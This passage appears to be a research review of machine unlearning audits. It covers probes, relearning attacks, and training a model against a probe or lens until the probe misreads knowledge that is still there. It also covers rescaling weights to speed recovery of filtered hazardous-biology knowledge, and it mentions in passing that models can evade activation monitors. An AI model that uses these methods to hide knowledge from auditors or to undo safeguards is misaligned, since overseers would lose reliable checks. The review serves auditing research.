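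Probes may also be poorly suited to testing for individual examples. When Yu and colleagues removed randomly chosen examples, probes separated forgotten examples from retained ones no better than chance. Randomly chosen examples have no common feature for a probe to find, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model still contains information about each one.

### How far the weights have moved

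Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that predicts which models will recover. The simplest candidate is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. Suppose a model's two weights were (2, 4) originally, (2.3, 3.6) after SCRUB and (8, 12) after retraining. The SCRUB model would be 0.5 away from the original, and the retrained model would be 10 away. In the experiments, the methods most vulnerable to fine-tuning, including SCRUB, moved the weights only a little, while more resistant methods generally moved them further.

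The second predictor, linear mode connectivity, tests the models that lie on the line between the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − λ) · original weights + λ · unlearned weights

In the example, the halfway point between the original and SCRUB is (2.15, 3.8). The two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and a barrier separates them if accuracy collapses in between.

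Training can be pictured as moving downhill in a landscape where each position is a set of weights and height is the error on the training images. The original model lies at the bottom of a valley. SCRUB moves it a short way up the side of the same valley, so further training on the retained images can bring it back down to where it started. The retrained model lies in another valley, beyond a ridge. Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model, but a clear one between the original and the retrained model. The picture also fits their finding that fine-tuning on new images instead of the retain set restored somewhat less, perhaps because only the retained images had helped to shape the original valley.

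They used these findings to design more resistant methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set. After 100 passes of unlearning, it had 45.8% accuracy on the forgotten images, and fine-tuning on the retain set raised this to only 58.6%. Another method created a barrier without moving the weights far. It was less resistant, so distance predicted resistance better than the barrier did. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

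Rounding the weights restored forgotten text in language models but restored nothing in these classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes each weight less in very large models.

Measuring distance requires only the original and unlearned models, which a developer already has, so it would be practical for language models that are too expensive to retrain. But the study gives no distance beyond which a model is safe, and distance alone can't prove that the knowledge was removed. In many networks, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it changes the weights a great deal but leaves every answer the same.

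## Models trained to change what the probe reads

In most of these cases, the unlearning method had no access to the probe that later tested it. A developer can instead train a model until a probe fails, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did with their decoders. A low probe score may then mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that training has moved it somewhere the probe does not measure.

### Removing an attribute from a representation

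Researchers ran into this problem before anyone tried to unlearn hazardous knowledge. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to judge the sentiment of tweets without encoding the writer's race. Their dataset used wording and location as a proxy for race. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict race from the network's activations, while the network learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, throughout training, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

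Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is half a point, so luck cannot explain the gap from the 50% expected by guessing. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%. A classifier reached 64.5% on a network trained without an adversary, so the adversarial training had removed some information, but judging by the adversary's own score, it appeared to have removed all of it. The new classifier probably did better than the adversary because it learned from fixed activations, while the network kept changing as the adversary trained. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's score to 54.8%, and no variant removed the information completely.

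Linear erasure does not use an adversary. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, deleted the direction it used, and repeated the process with a new classifier trained on what was left. They applied this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to word vectors in which a linear classifier could at first perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

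Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. Equal averages are sufficient because the usual losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activations. If all classes share the same average, the probe can do no better than ignore the activations. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. It deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, an early language model, while twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable.

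The earlier example in which the answer depends on whether two signs agree meets the LEACE condition, because both classes average (0, 0). Yet multiplying the two activations gives every answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) repeats the warning about nonlinear readers and adds that a linear score can still be informative when the class averages are equal. For example, a score could be −1 for four members of class A, 4 for the fifth, and 0 for every member of class B. Both classes average 0, but if we pair each member of A with each member of B, the member of B scores higher in 80% of pairs.

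The guarantee also covers only one concept, labeled in advance, at the edited layer. Later layers can rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces, so Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to every layer in turn. They leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. They doubt that any edit could prevent every nonlinear method from recovering the concept without destroying other information, since in the worst case the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

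### A probe for memorized text

A memorized passage is harder to erase this way because there is no fixed label for "memorized". In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy built a probe for memorization and then trained models against that probe.

A probe can easily tell the MIT software license from a paraphrase by the wording alone. The paraphrase used here begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Rupa and Andy therefore trained each probe on several memorized texts and their paraphrases, then tested it on a pair held out of training. They put each of 24 neutral passages before every text and recorded the activations at the last token. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe to separate two sets of unmemorized paraphrases. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the probe classified 99.2% of held-out examples correctly, compared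 with 45.5% for the baseline.

The pool had only eight memorized texts, mostly software licenses and other boilerplate. A larger test with 30 documents from the model's training data gave similar results, with a peak accuracy of 96.5%. But a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights showed about three fifths of the average gap between probe and baseline. Much of that gap therefore reflects the texts and the architecture. By the last layer, the untrained model's gap had disappeared and the trained model's had not, which makes the late layers better evidence. Even there, the probe may partly detect how predictable a text is, since the memorized texts are far more predictable than their controls.

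The probe also missed memorized text. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite a new sentence almost perfectly, but the probe trained on the licenses and other boilerplate scored 50% on that sentence at nearly every layer. Memorization by fine-tuning at this scale therefore doesn't produce whatever the probe detects.

Changing a model's behavior often left the probe's accuracy high. Rupa and Andy trained a small test model that had memorized nine texts to imitate one that had memorized none. The trained model's probability of reciting a text fell from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still reached 92.2% accuracy on it, compared with 66.1% on the model it imitated. Changing the activations had little effect on behavior. When they deleted the probe's direction at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the gap at that layer fell from 64 to 16 points, but the probability of each memorized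 token fell by only about 5 to 11%.

### Training on one number per layer

Probe-geometry alignment (PGA) penalizes only what the probe reads. At each chosen layer d, the probe's direction is a vector w_d of length 1. The method minimizes

L_other + λ · average of (w_d · (h_memorized − h_control))²

L_other is the ordinary prediction loss on other text, and the average is over the layers and the pairs of texts. Suppose the activations for a memorized text and its control differ by (3, 1), and the probe reads only the first activation. The penalty is 3² = 9, and the second difference can stay at 1. A penalty on the whole difference would be 3² + 1² = 10 and would push both numbers toward zero. Training can rotate the direction w_d, so Rupa and Andy refit it every 25 steps.

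In Pythia-70M, PGA made a typical memorized token about 26 times less likely, while perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216. Training the model to answer "I don't know" made memorized tokens only about three times less likely and raised perplexity to 241. PGA lowered log-probability on the memorized text 59 times as much as on other text, compared with 9 times for the best version of the penalty on the whole difference. PGA's ratio fell to 27 when Rupa and Andy used a different set of other text. Deleting the probe's direction had barely affected recitation, so the drop in recall under PGA probably comes from the other changes that training makes to the weights.

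A fresh probe on the last layer of the PGA model then classified every held-out text incorrectly. An auditor who expects a probe to score 50% when knowledge has been erased might mistake 0% for even more thorough erasure.

### Accuracy below chance

A probe that detects no signal in the activations is right about half the time. A probe that is wrong every time must therefore be detecting a signal and assigning it the opposite label.

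Suppose a pool has three memorized texts, each paired with a control, and the model has one activation. Before the model is trained, the activation is 3 on memorized texts and −3 on controls, so a probe trained on any two pairs classifies the third correctly. Training the model changes the values to 2, −1 and −1 for the memorized texts and −2, 1 and 1 for their controls, so both classes average 0. A probe trained on the second and third pairs associates negative activations with memorized texts and gets both texts in the first pair wrong. A probe trained on the first pair and one other associates positive activations with memorized texts, because the first pair's values are larger, and gets both texts in the remaining pair wrong. Across the three held-out pairs, the probes classify 0 of 6 texts correctly, and reversing every answer gives 6 out of 6.

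Elazar and Goldberg had already pointed out that accuracies below 50% are as informative as those above it. In one of their runs the new classifier was right about an author's gender 42.8% of the time, so reversing its answers would give 57.2%. Rupa and Andy correct for this by reporting the larger of the two values:

corrected accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

The table gives their results after alignment, in percent. The small test model is the same kind as the one in the imitation experiment.

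| Model | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small test model | 18.9 | 81.1 |
| Pythia-70M | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 6.1 | 93.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.7 | 58.3 |

The correction inflates the scores of probes that guess at random, because the corrected score can never fall below 50%. Such a probe averages 65.6% on seven texts and 57.2% on 30. An auditor therefore needs a baseline from the same data. Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times, trained new probes each time and recorded the corrected accuracy. For the best of five layers in Pythia-70M, 5% of the shuffled runs reached 92.9% or more.

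By that standard, seven texts are too few to show much. In the comparison of unlearning methods on Pythia-70M, the probe scored 92.9% on the original model and on three of the four models treated with earlier methods. These scores come from a single layer, so the threshold would be lower, but they only weakly support the claim that the methods left the memorized text readable. The 58.3% for Mistral-7B, from a pool of five texts, is lower than guessing would score on average.

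The corrected score can also overstate what an auditor could recover. In the example, reversing the answers works because the differences between memorized texts and controls sum to zero, so the two training pairs together always point opposite to the third. A probe trained on all three pairs would have a weight of zero and could not classify a fourth text. PGA pushes the average difference in its pool toward zero, so part of the reversal may come from leaving out one text at a time. The GPT-2 Medium result fits this explanation. Rupa and Andy did not train that model. They deleted two directions from its activations, and a deletion can't reverse a difference. They did not test the aligned models on memorized texts outside the pool, which would help settle the question.

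Other probes did better than the one PGA had trained against. PGA aligned only the last token, and a linear probe on the average of all tokens reached 91 to 96% in the middle layers of Pythia-70M. When Rupa and Andy extended the penalty to these averages, that probe fell to about 55%, but the best of eight kinds of classifier still reached 78.9% at one of those layers and 92.9% at the last layer. There were so few texts that some of this success may be luck. Rupa and Andy ran relearning tests only on other edits, so we don't know how easily the model would relearn the text after PGA.

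### A score that forecasts recovery

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, did test relearning, and they compared a score used only for measurement with the same score used in training. Their score, J-Access, builds on the logit lens, which assumes that middle and late layers encode things in the same way. To avoid that assumption, the Jacobian lens first multiplies the activations h at layer ℓ by a matrix J_ℓ:

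token scores = W · Norm(J_ℓ h)

J_ℓ contains the average rate at which each activation in a late layer changes with each activation in layer ℓ, measured on generic text. Norm is the model's normalization and W is its output layer.

Song and colleagues used questions that point to one of TOFU's invented authors without giving the name. They kept only those on which the unlearned model did not produce the name, and checked whether part of it ranked among the lens's top ten tokens at any of several middle and late layers. If A is the share of questions on which it did, then

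J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / (A_original − A_retrained)

Suppose the name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in a model trained without the forgotten authors, and 40% in the unlearned model. The score is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.6. A score of 1 means the unlearned model matches the original, and 0 means it matches the model trained without those authors.

Of 398 public models treated with eight unlearning methods, 85% had more access to the names than the reference, and the median score was 0.69. Medians for individual methods ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for one form of "I don't know" training, with RMU at 0.88. The score broadly agreed with Lee, Kim and Jo's patching score, which tests erasure differently.

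Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of these models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They gave the retrained reference the same fine-tuning and subtracted its gains, so ordinary learning should not count as recovery. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The correlation with the amount recovered was weaker, at 0.35, although it rose to 0.45 when they compared only models treated with the same method. It was only 0.18 among models that had already passed the benchmark's test of forgetting, the group for which an auditor would most need a forecast.

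The score could not predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues tested a broader version that also counted words from the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it separated returning facts from the rest at 0.504 when they decided in advance whether a higher or lower score should predict recovery, and at 0.555 when they did not. The model's probability of giving the right answer before fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route that many facts share, as Hong and colleagues' patching experiments had indicated. Fine-tuning on a few authors would then reopen the route for the others, and the score would measure how badly the route is blocked in the whole model.

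### The same score as a training target

Song and colleagues next added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning objective, with three training runs at each penalty strength. The table uses Lee, Kim and Jo's patching score, where 1 means fully erased. Utility measures the model's other abilities, and the last column gives the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning.

| Penalty | J-Access | Patching score | Utility | Facts returned |
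|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |

The penalty lowered the lens score, but more knowledge came back after fine-tuning. The patching score hardly changed, which suggests that the model kept about as much knowledge in a form the lens reads less well. Since utility fell, the penalty may instead have damaged representations that many facts share, as Sondej and Yang found with other methods, and fine-tuning may then have repaired them.

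A low J-Access score was a better sign that the facts would stay forgotten if the model had been trained without the penalty. One model treated with Gradient Difference had a J-Access of 0.09 and a patching score of 0.97, and only 2.5% of the facts returned. Another model treated with the same method had a J-Access of 0.62 and a patching score of 0.34, and 80% returned. J-Access therefore predicted recovery when the developers had not trained on it, but no longer did once they had. Other researchers have found that models can also evade monitors that read their activations for signs of harmful behavior.

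### Why training against decoders worked better

PARS also trained a model to make its decoders fail, yet that model recovered less of the forgotten news text than models treated with other methods. One possible reason is that PARS's decoders are stronger than the Jacobian lens. They are full output layers that keep training on the forgotten text as the model changes, while the lens is derived from generic text and isn't trained to find the forgotten facts. A small shift in the activations may be enough to lower the lens's score, but a decoder that keeps learning can adapt to the shift.

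PGA also refits its probe but leaves information that other probes can read, so retraining the probe or decoder is not enough by itself. PGA's probe reads one direction at one token, whereas PARS's decoders have to predict every token of the forgotten passages. Hiding a passage from those decoders would require changing much more of what the model computes.

The difference may also come from the tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning test may favor a model that learns slowly, whereas Song and colleagues tested models on authors who did not appear in the fine-tuning data. PARS also did no better than NPO on TOFU, the benchmark both studies used. Nobody has tried Song and colleagues' attack on a PARS model, so the method's advantage on the news text is not yet good evidence that training against a strong reader removes knowledge from the weights.

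## A representation with no information that recovers in one training step

When any of the decoders described so far fails to find the answer, a better one might still succeed. LEACE comes closest to ruling this out, but its guarantee covers only linear probes. Even if a developer could prove that no decoder of any kind can read the answer from a model's activations, fine-tuning could still restore the ability at once. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, where the simplest example recovers in a single training step.

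### One weight, one step

The model in the example has one weight, a. Its input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y equals X. The representation is aX, which is also the prediction. If unlearning sets a to 0, the representation is 0 for both inputs, so no decoder can do better than chance. The mutual information between the representation and the answer is zero.

Now someone fine-tunes the model. The loss is half the squared error, and because Y = X and X² = 1, it is the same for both inputs:

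loss = ½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient with respect to a is a − 1, which equals −1 when a is 0. Gradient descent subtracts the step size times the gradient, so a step size of 1 gives a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1. The model now predicts perfectly, with a loss of 0. Even a step size of 0.1 would give a = 0.1, which would make the sign of the prediction right for both inputs.

Fine-tuning on a single example with X = +1 also makes the model correct for X = −1. The model learns the rule from the fine-tuning data, although in a retraining test this would look like hidden knowledge coming back. The weight of 0 held no trace of the rule, because if the correct answer had been −X, unlearning would have left the same 0, and the first step would have moved it to −1. This case therefore also meets the weight-level definition of removal. The model had kept only its access to X and a weight that could connect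 X to the prediction.

Quick recovery therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was still stored. Deeb and Roger largely avoid this problem by using independent facts, but it remains for skills and for subjects where a few examples reveal a general pattern.

### Equally empty, but only one can learn

Add a second weight, so that the representation is abX. It is always 0 at (a, b) = (0, 1) and also at (0, 0). Both settings have zero information about the answer, and both perfectly minimize an unlearning loss that pushes the representation toward 0. The fine-tuning loss is now ½(ab − 1)², with these gradients:

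gradient for a = b(ab − 1)
gradient for b = a(ab − 1)

At (0, 1) the gradients are −1 and 0. One step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), where the model predicts perfectly. At (0, 0) both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never changes the parameters. An auditor who reads only the representation cannot tell these two models apart.

The model at (0, 0) is not safe either. Gradient descent fails at exactly that point, but anyone who has the weights can change them by hand first. If b starts at 0.01 instead of 0, eight steps of size 1 bring ab to about 0.96.

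### Why identical outputs can hide different gradients

The information in a representation depends only on its outputs at the current weights. Training depends on how those outputs would change if the weights changed, which the current outputs do not determine. Rosati and colleagues prove this for any layer of the form Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a set of fixed features of the input. Setting W to 0 and b to a constant makes the output the same for every input, which removes all information about the answer. But the rate at which the output changes with W depends only on φ(x), so it stays the same.

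Transformers also allow changes to the weights that affect training without changing any output. Attention compares token positions by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, which the model computes with separate weight matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by a number and dividing the key matrix by the same number leaves every product unchanged.

Suppose the query weight and the key weight are both 2, so their product is 4, and the loss rises by 1 for every unit the product rises. The gradient for each weight equals the other weight, so both gradients are 2. A step of size 0.01 takes both weights to 1.98 and lowers the product to 3.92. Multiplying the original query weight by 8 and dividing the original key weight by 8 gives weights of 16 and 0.25, and the product is still 4. The gradients are then 0.25 and 16, so the same step takes the weights to about 16.00 and 0.09 and lowers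 the product to 1.44. The step changes the product 32 times as much in the second model, even though both models had identical outputs before it.

Under plain gradient descent, rescaling by α is equivalent to dividing the queries' learning rate by α² and multiplying the keys' learning rate by α². A larger step can speed up learning or overshoot, so rescaling can make recovery faster or slower. Because all the rescaled versions reveal the same information, Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of slow recovery based only on information would have to hold for the version that recovers fastest.

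*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that the effect occurs with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, as well as with plain gradient descent, even though AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradients. AdamW moves the weights of both versions by about the same amount, which is too little for the enlarged matrix and too much for the shrunken one. When Kim rescaled a partly trained model with 124 million weights and resumed training, its loss at the restart barely changed, but its final perplexity was 3.78 higher.

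### Recovery in small language models

Rosati and colleagues built a version of the empty representation on top of Pythia-160M, a small language model that they kept frozen. The task was to sort news articles into four categories. Two matrices, B and A, processed the model's final activations h one after the other, and a classifier read the result:

representation = A(s · B h)

They set A to 0, which made the representation 0 for every article, and then trained only A. The number s does not affect the outputs while A is 0, but it controls the size of the gradients. The table shows results from five runs at each scale. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

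| Scale s | Median steps to 70% accuracy | Test accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 0.125 | 11 | 82.5% |
| 0.05 | 51 | 80.0% |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1% |
| 0.015 | not reached | 66.0% |
| 0.01 | not reached | 31.4% |

The models at the top and bottom of the table gave identical outputs before training. The models that recover slowly have no lasting protection, because shrinking s has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². At s = 0.02, an attacker could make the model recover in one step by raising the learning rate 2,500-fold.

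This experiment is weaker than the one-weight example in one respect. Rosati and colleagues had trained B and the classifier on the same news task before freezing them, so those weights still contained knowledge of the categories. The result shows that a representation with no information can occur between weights that contain this knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model without the knowledge would recover as fast.

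A second experiment used an actual unlearning procedure on BERT-Tiny, a language model with two transformer layers. After training on the news task, the model distinguished world news from business news with 91.7% accuracy. Rosati and colleagues then pushed its activations on those articles toward its activations on sports and technology articles, while training it to keep classifying sports and technology articles correctly. Accuracy on world and business news fell to 53.4%, close to chance, while accuracy on the other two categories was 96.3%.

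The information that a linear probe could extract from the last layer fell from 0.457 to 0.115 nats, out of a possible 0.693. The same probe extracted 0.140 nats from a BERT-Tiny with random weights, so by this measure the scrubbed model's last layer held less usable information than an untrained network's. The scrubbed model recovered in 252 steps on average over three runs, while the random network had not recovered after 1,000.

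In one of the three runs, recovery took 280 steps. After Rosati and colleagues rescaled that model's queries and keys by a factor of 32, which changed neither its outputs nor its probe readings, recovery took 25 steps. They made this comparison on only one run. Both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

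The most contested part of the paper concerns models that never saw the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8–10% of documents. The filtered model answered 39.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. The researchers observed no loss of other abilities.

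Part of both scores came from guessable questions, since three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the filtered model scored 34.7% and the unfiltered one 43.2%. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had merely left a model unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered model and one with a weaker filter on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by only about two points, and a large gap remained.

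O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterward. But they wrote that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and that this much fine-tuning is "not a very large amount".

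Rosati and colleagues tested the same filtered and unfiltered models with a different attack. They fine-tuned on most of the WMDP questions for 293 steps and tested on 100 others, with three runs per model. They also rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly.

| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
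|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues write that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", though they later limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

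The stronger claim goes further than the experiment supports. Training on test questions is a different attack from training on papers, and it can teach a model to exploit clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the full WMDP biology test right, which is about what the filtered model scored on new questions in this experiment. The standard error is also about five points, because there were only 100 test questions. Rosati and colleagues did not rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster, though an attacker could, so the gap between the two models if both were rescaled is unknown.

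The slowed unfiltered model is stronger evidence for their case, because it had trained on the text that the filter removed, yet it took longer than the filtered model to reach 60% and ended up slightly less accurate on new questions. Slow recovery in this test is therefore not evidence that a model never learned the material.

An auditor can protect against this particular change by using a method Kim describes, which balances every such pair of matrices so that both have the same overall size. All rescaled versions of a model then have the same weights. Balancing makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not identify the fastest possible attack. In the earlier example with a product of 4, the balanced weights of 2 and 2 are the slowest version.

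The attacker's settings matter even without rescaling. An earlier paper from the same group, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the filtered model had reached only 47.6% on the biology questions after 510 steps. With a learning rate three times as high, it passed 60% after about 126 steps.

There is also evidence, not based on fine-tuning speed, that filtering limits what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Rescaling can't affect that comparison, which involves no fine-tuning, but it could affect their other main result, that filtering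 resisted fine-tuning ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

### What relearning speed measures

Researchers have long used fast relearning as a sign of hidden knowledge. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) argued that if an unlearned image classifier quickly regains its accuracy, the information is probably still in its weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, a score that divides the time the unlearned model needs to relearn the material by the time a model that never learned it needs. A value near 1 indicates successful unlearning, and a much lower value suggests that information remains.

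The BERT experiment shows how this index can mislead. A pretrained BERT-Tiny that had never trained on the news task reached the same standard in 75 steps, compared with 252 for the scrubbed model. General language ability was apparently enough to learn the distinction quickly. In the run that took 280 steps, the scrubbed model's index would be 280/75, or 3.7, suggesting very thorough forgetting. After the rescaling, which left the model's outputs and activations unchanged, the index would be 25/75, or 0.33, suggesting that much of the knowledge remained.

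Rosati and colleagues note that the comparison with the untrained model is imperfect. That model classified only 34.1% of sports and technology articles correctly, so the two models differed in more than what they had learned about world and business news. BERT's original training text may also have contained similar news. But the change from 280 steps to 25 does not depend on this comparison.

Models that never trained on the removed text can also differ greatly in how fast they learn it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared models whose starting data excluded most medical documents, measuring how much medical text each then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion weights, a model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, and adding RMU afterward raised this only to 0.15 million. Another model was also regularly updated throughout pretraining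 to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. It needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

The extra updates may have suppressed medical knowledge from the remaining text, which could explain some of that difference. But the RMU model did even worse on medical questions before fine-tuning and still caught up with about a fourteenth as much text. A model's starting performance is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will learn. All the models eventually reached the unfiltered model's level.

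A model that never had the knowledge can acquire it if it is trained on enough of the missing data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, excluded viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the excluded families restored almost all the lost performance, using about $80 of computing time for the largest model. Most of the recovery must have been new learning, because the models had not trained on those proteins before.

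Relearning can also slow down when the information is still fully present. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model whose prediction is a single number, θ, starting at 0. It trains once on a harmful example with the answer Y, either +1 or −1, and several times on safe examples with the answer 0. Each step moves θ halfway to the current answer. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.5Y. If three safe examples follow it, θ shrinks to 0.0625Y. The sign of θ gives Y in both cases, so θ holds the same one bit of information. If the model then trains on the harmful example again, its loss falls below 0.01 after two steps in the first case and three in the second.

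They saw a similar trend in Pythia-160M, which generally relearned a task faster when the original training on it came later among other text. But they did not measure how much information Pythia's weights held.

### A limit on guarantees

Readable information can still serve as a warning. Song and colleagues found that models with higher J-Access tended to recover more, even after controlling for the models' behavior and general abilities, with a correlation of 0.33. Among models treated with the same method, the correlation for the broader version of the score reached 0.71. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also reports strong correlations between the knowledge left in a model's representations and the success of attacks, for models with up to 7 billion weights.

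These correlations are compatible with the one-weight example. A tendency across models treated with common methods can help an auditor decide which models to examine further, but a guarantee must also cover the exceptions. Rosati and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion, writing that unlearning and filtering can still slow an attack but that proving this requires assumptions about how the attack changes the weights.

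The result also applies only to people who can train the model. If a representation contains no information about the answer for a given set of inputs, nobody can extract the answer from it on those inputs without changing the weights. The BERT experiment did not show that the information was completely absent, because it measured only what a linear probe could use, and some usable information remained.

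## What the cases share and what a probe audit can establish

The probes and decoders in these cases failed for different reasons, and a better probe would have fixed only some of the failures. Sometimes the signal is still there but has changed sign, as with the memorization probe that got every text wrong. The same can happen to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then used five methods to make it forget some of this information. After one form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then considered only letters and digits and picked the least likely one at each position, which recovered up to 97%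 of the forgotten postcodes. If a postcode starts with K, unlearning may push K from first place among the 26 letters to last, where it is just as easy to identify. Postcodes in this format have about 17.6 million possible values, so guessing can't explain the result. Rounding the weights, which had restored much in other experiments, recovered little here.

The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

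| Case | What the probe or test read | What brought the knowledge back | Why the reading missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, multiple-choice biology | Letter of the correct option, at every layer | Deleting the added direction | The lookup never ran |
| ELM, multiple-choice biology | Letter of the correct option, on plain questions | Hindi text before the question | Wrong prompt |
| Memorized biographies | Employer, at the person's name | The beginning of the biography | Wrong position |
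| RMU, open questions | Letter of the correct option | Decoders that write out an answer | Wrong kind of reader |
| Activation oracle | The oracle's answer about a secret word | Linear probes on the oracle's own activations | Wrong kind of reader |
| Probe-geometry alignment | Whether a text was memorized | Reversing the probe's answers | Reversed readout |
| Invented postcodes | Most likely tokens | Least likely tokens | Reversed readout |
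| Historical dates in Llama 3 | The model's answers | Fine-tuning on other dates | Information only in the weights |
| 500 airplane photographs, SCRUB | The model's answers | Fine-tuning on retained images | Information only in the weights |
| One-weight model | Everything any decoder could read | One training step | Information only in the response to training |

Three entries need a qualification. Reversing the aligned probe restored the reading but not the model's ability to recite the texts. Nobody trained probes on the models that had forgotten the dates or the photographs, so "only in the weights" is an inference for those two entries.

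### Which failures a better probe would fix

The wrong kind of reader and the reversed readout are measurement faults, and an auditor can correct both without changing the model. To address the wrong kind of reader, the auditor can add decoders that write out answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question if unlearning disturbs the ranking of a few candidate tokens at a single position, so the model could still hold a lot of other content. To detect a reversed readout, the auditor can score each probe in both directions and compare the result with that from shuffled labels.

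Probing at the wrong position is also easy to correct, as long as the input contains the words that trigger the fact. One run of the model produces activations at every layer and position, so checking all of them takes little compute. A wrong prompt is harder to correct because there is no complete list of prompts to try. An auditor who tried only English filler on the ELM models would have missed most of what Hindi filler recovered.

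If the lookup for a fact never runs, a better probe can find at most traces of the fact. Fully recovering the knowledge after RMU required editing the activations. An auditor can train a probe on the edited model, but any recovery is then due mostly to the edit. No probe can find a fact if none of the tested inputs trigger its lookup.

Even the best possible probe cannot rule out that a model will recover quickly. No decoder could read the answer from the activations of the one-weight model from Rosati and colleagues, but the model still recovered in one step.

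Reading activations is more promising for monitoring what a model is computing now than for certifying that it lacks some knowledge, since the knowledge may not be in use when the auditor looks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that inspecting activations has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team there does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

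### Comparing the original and unlearned models

An auditor who has both the original and the unlearned model can ask what their activations have in common. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych run the same texts through both models and train probes to predict whether each text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be that label, B the original model's activations and U the unlearned model's. The information in B about Y has two parts:

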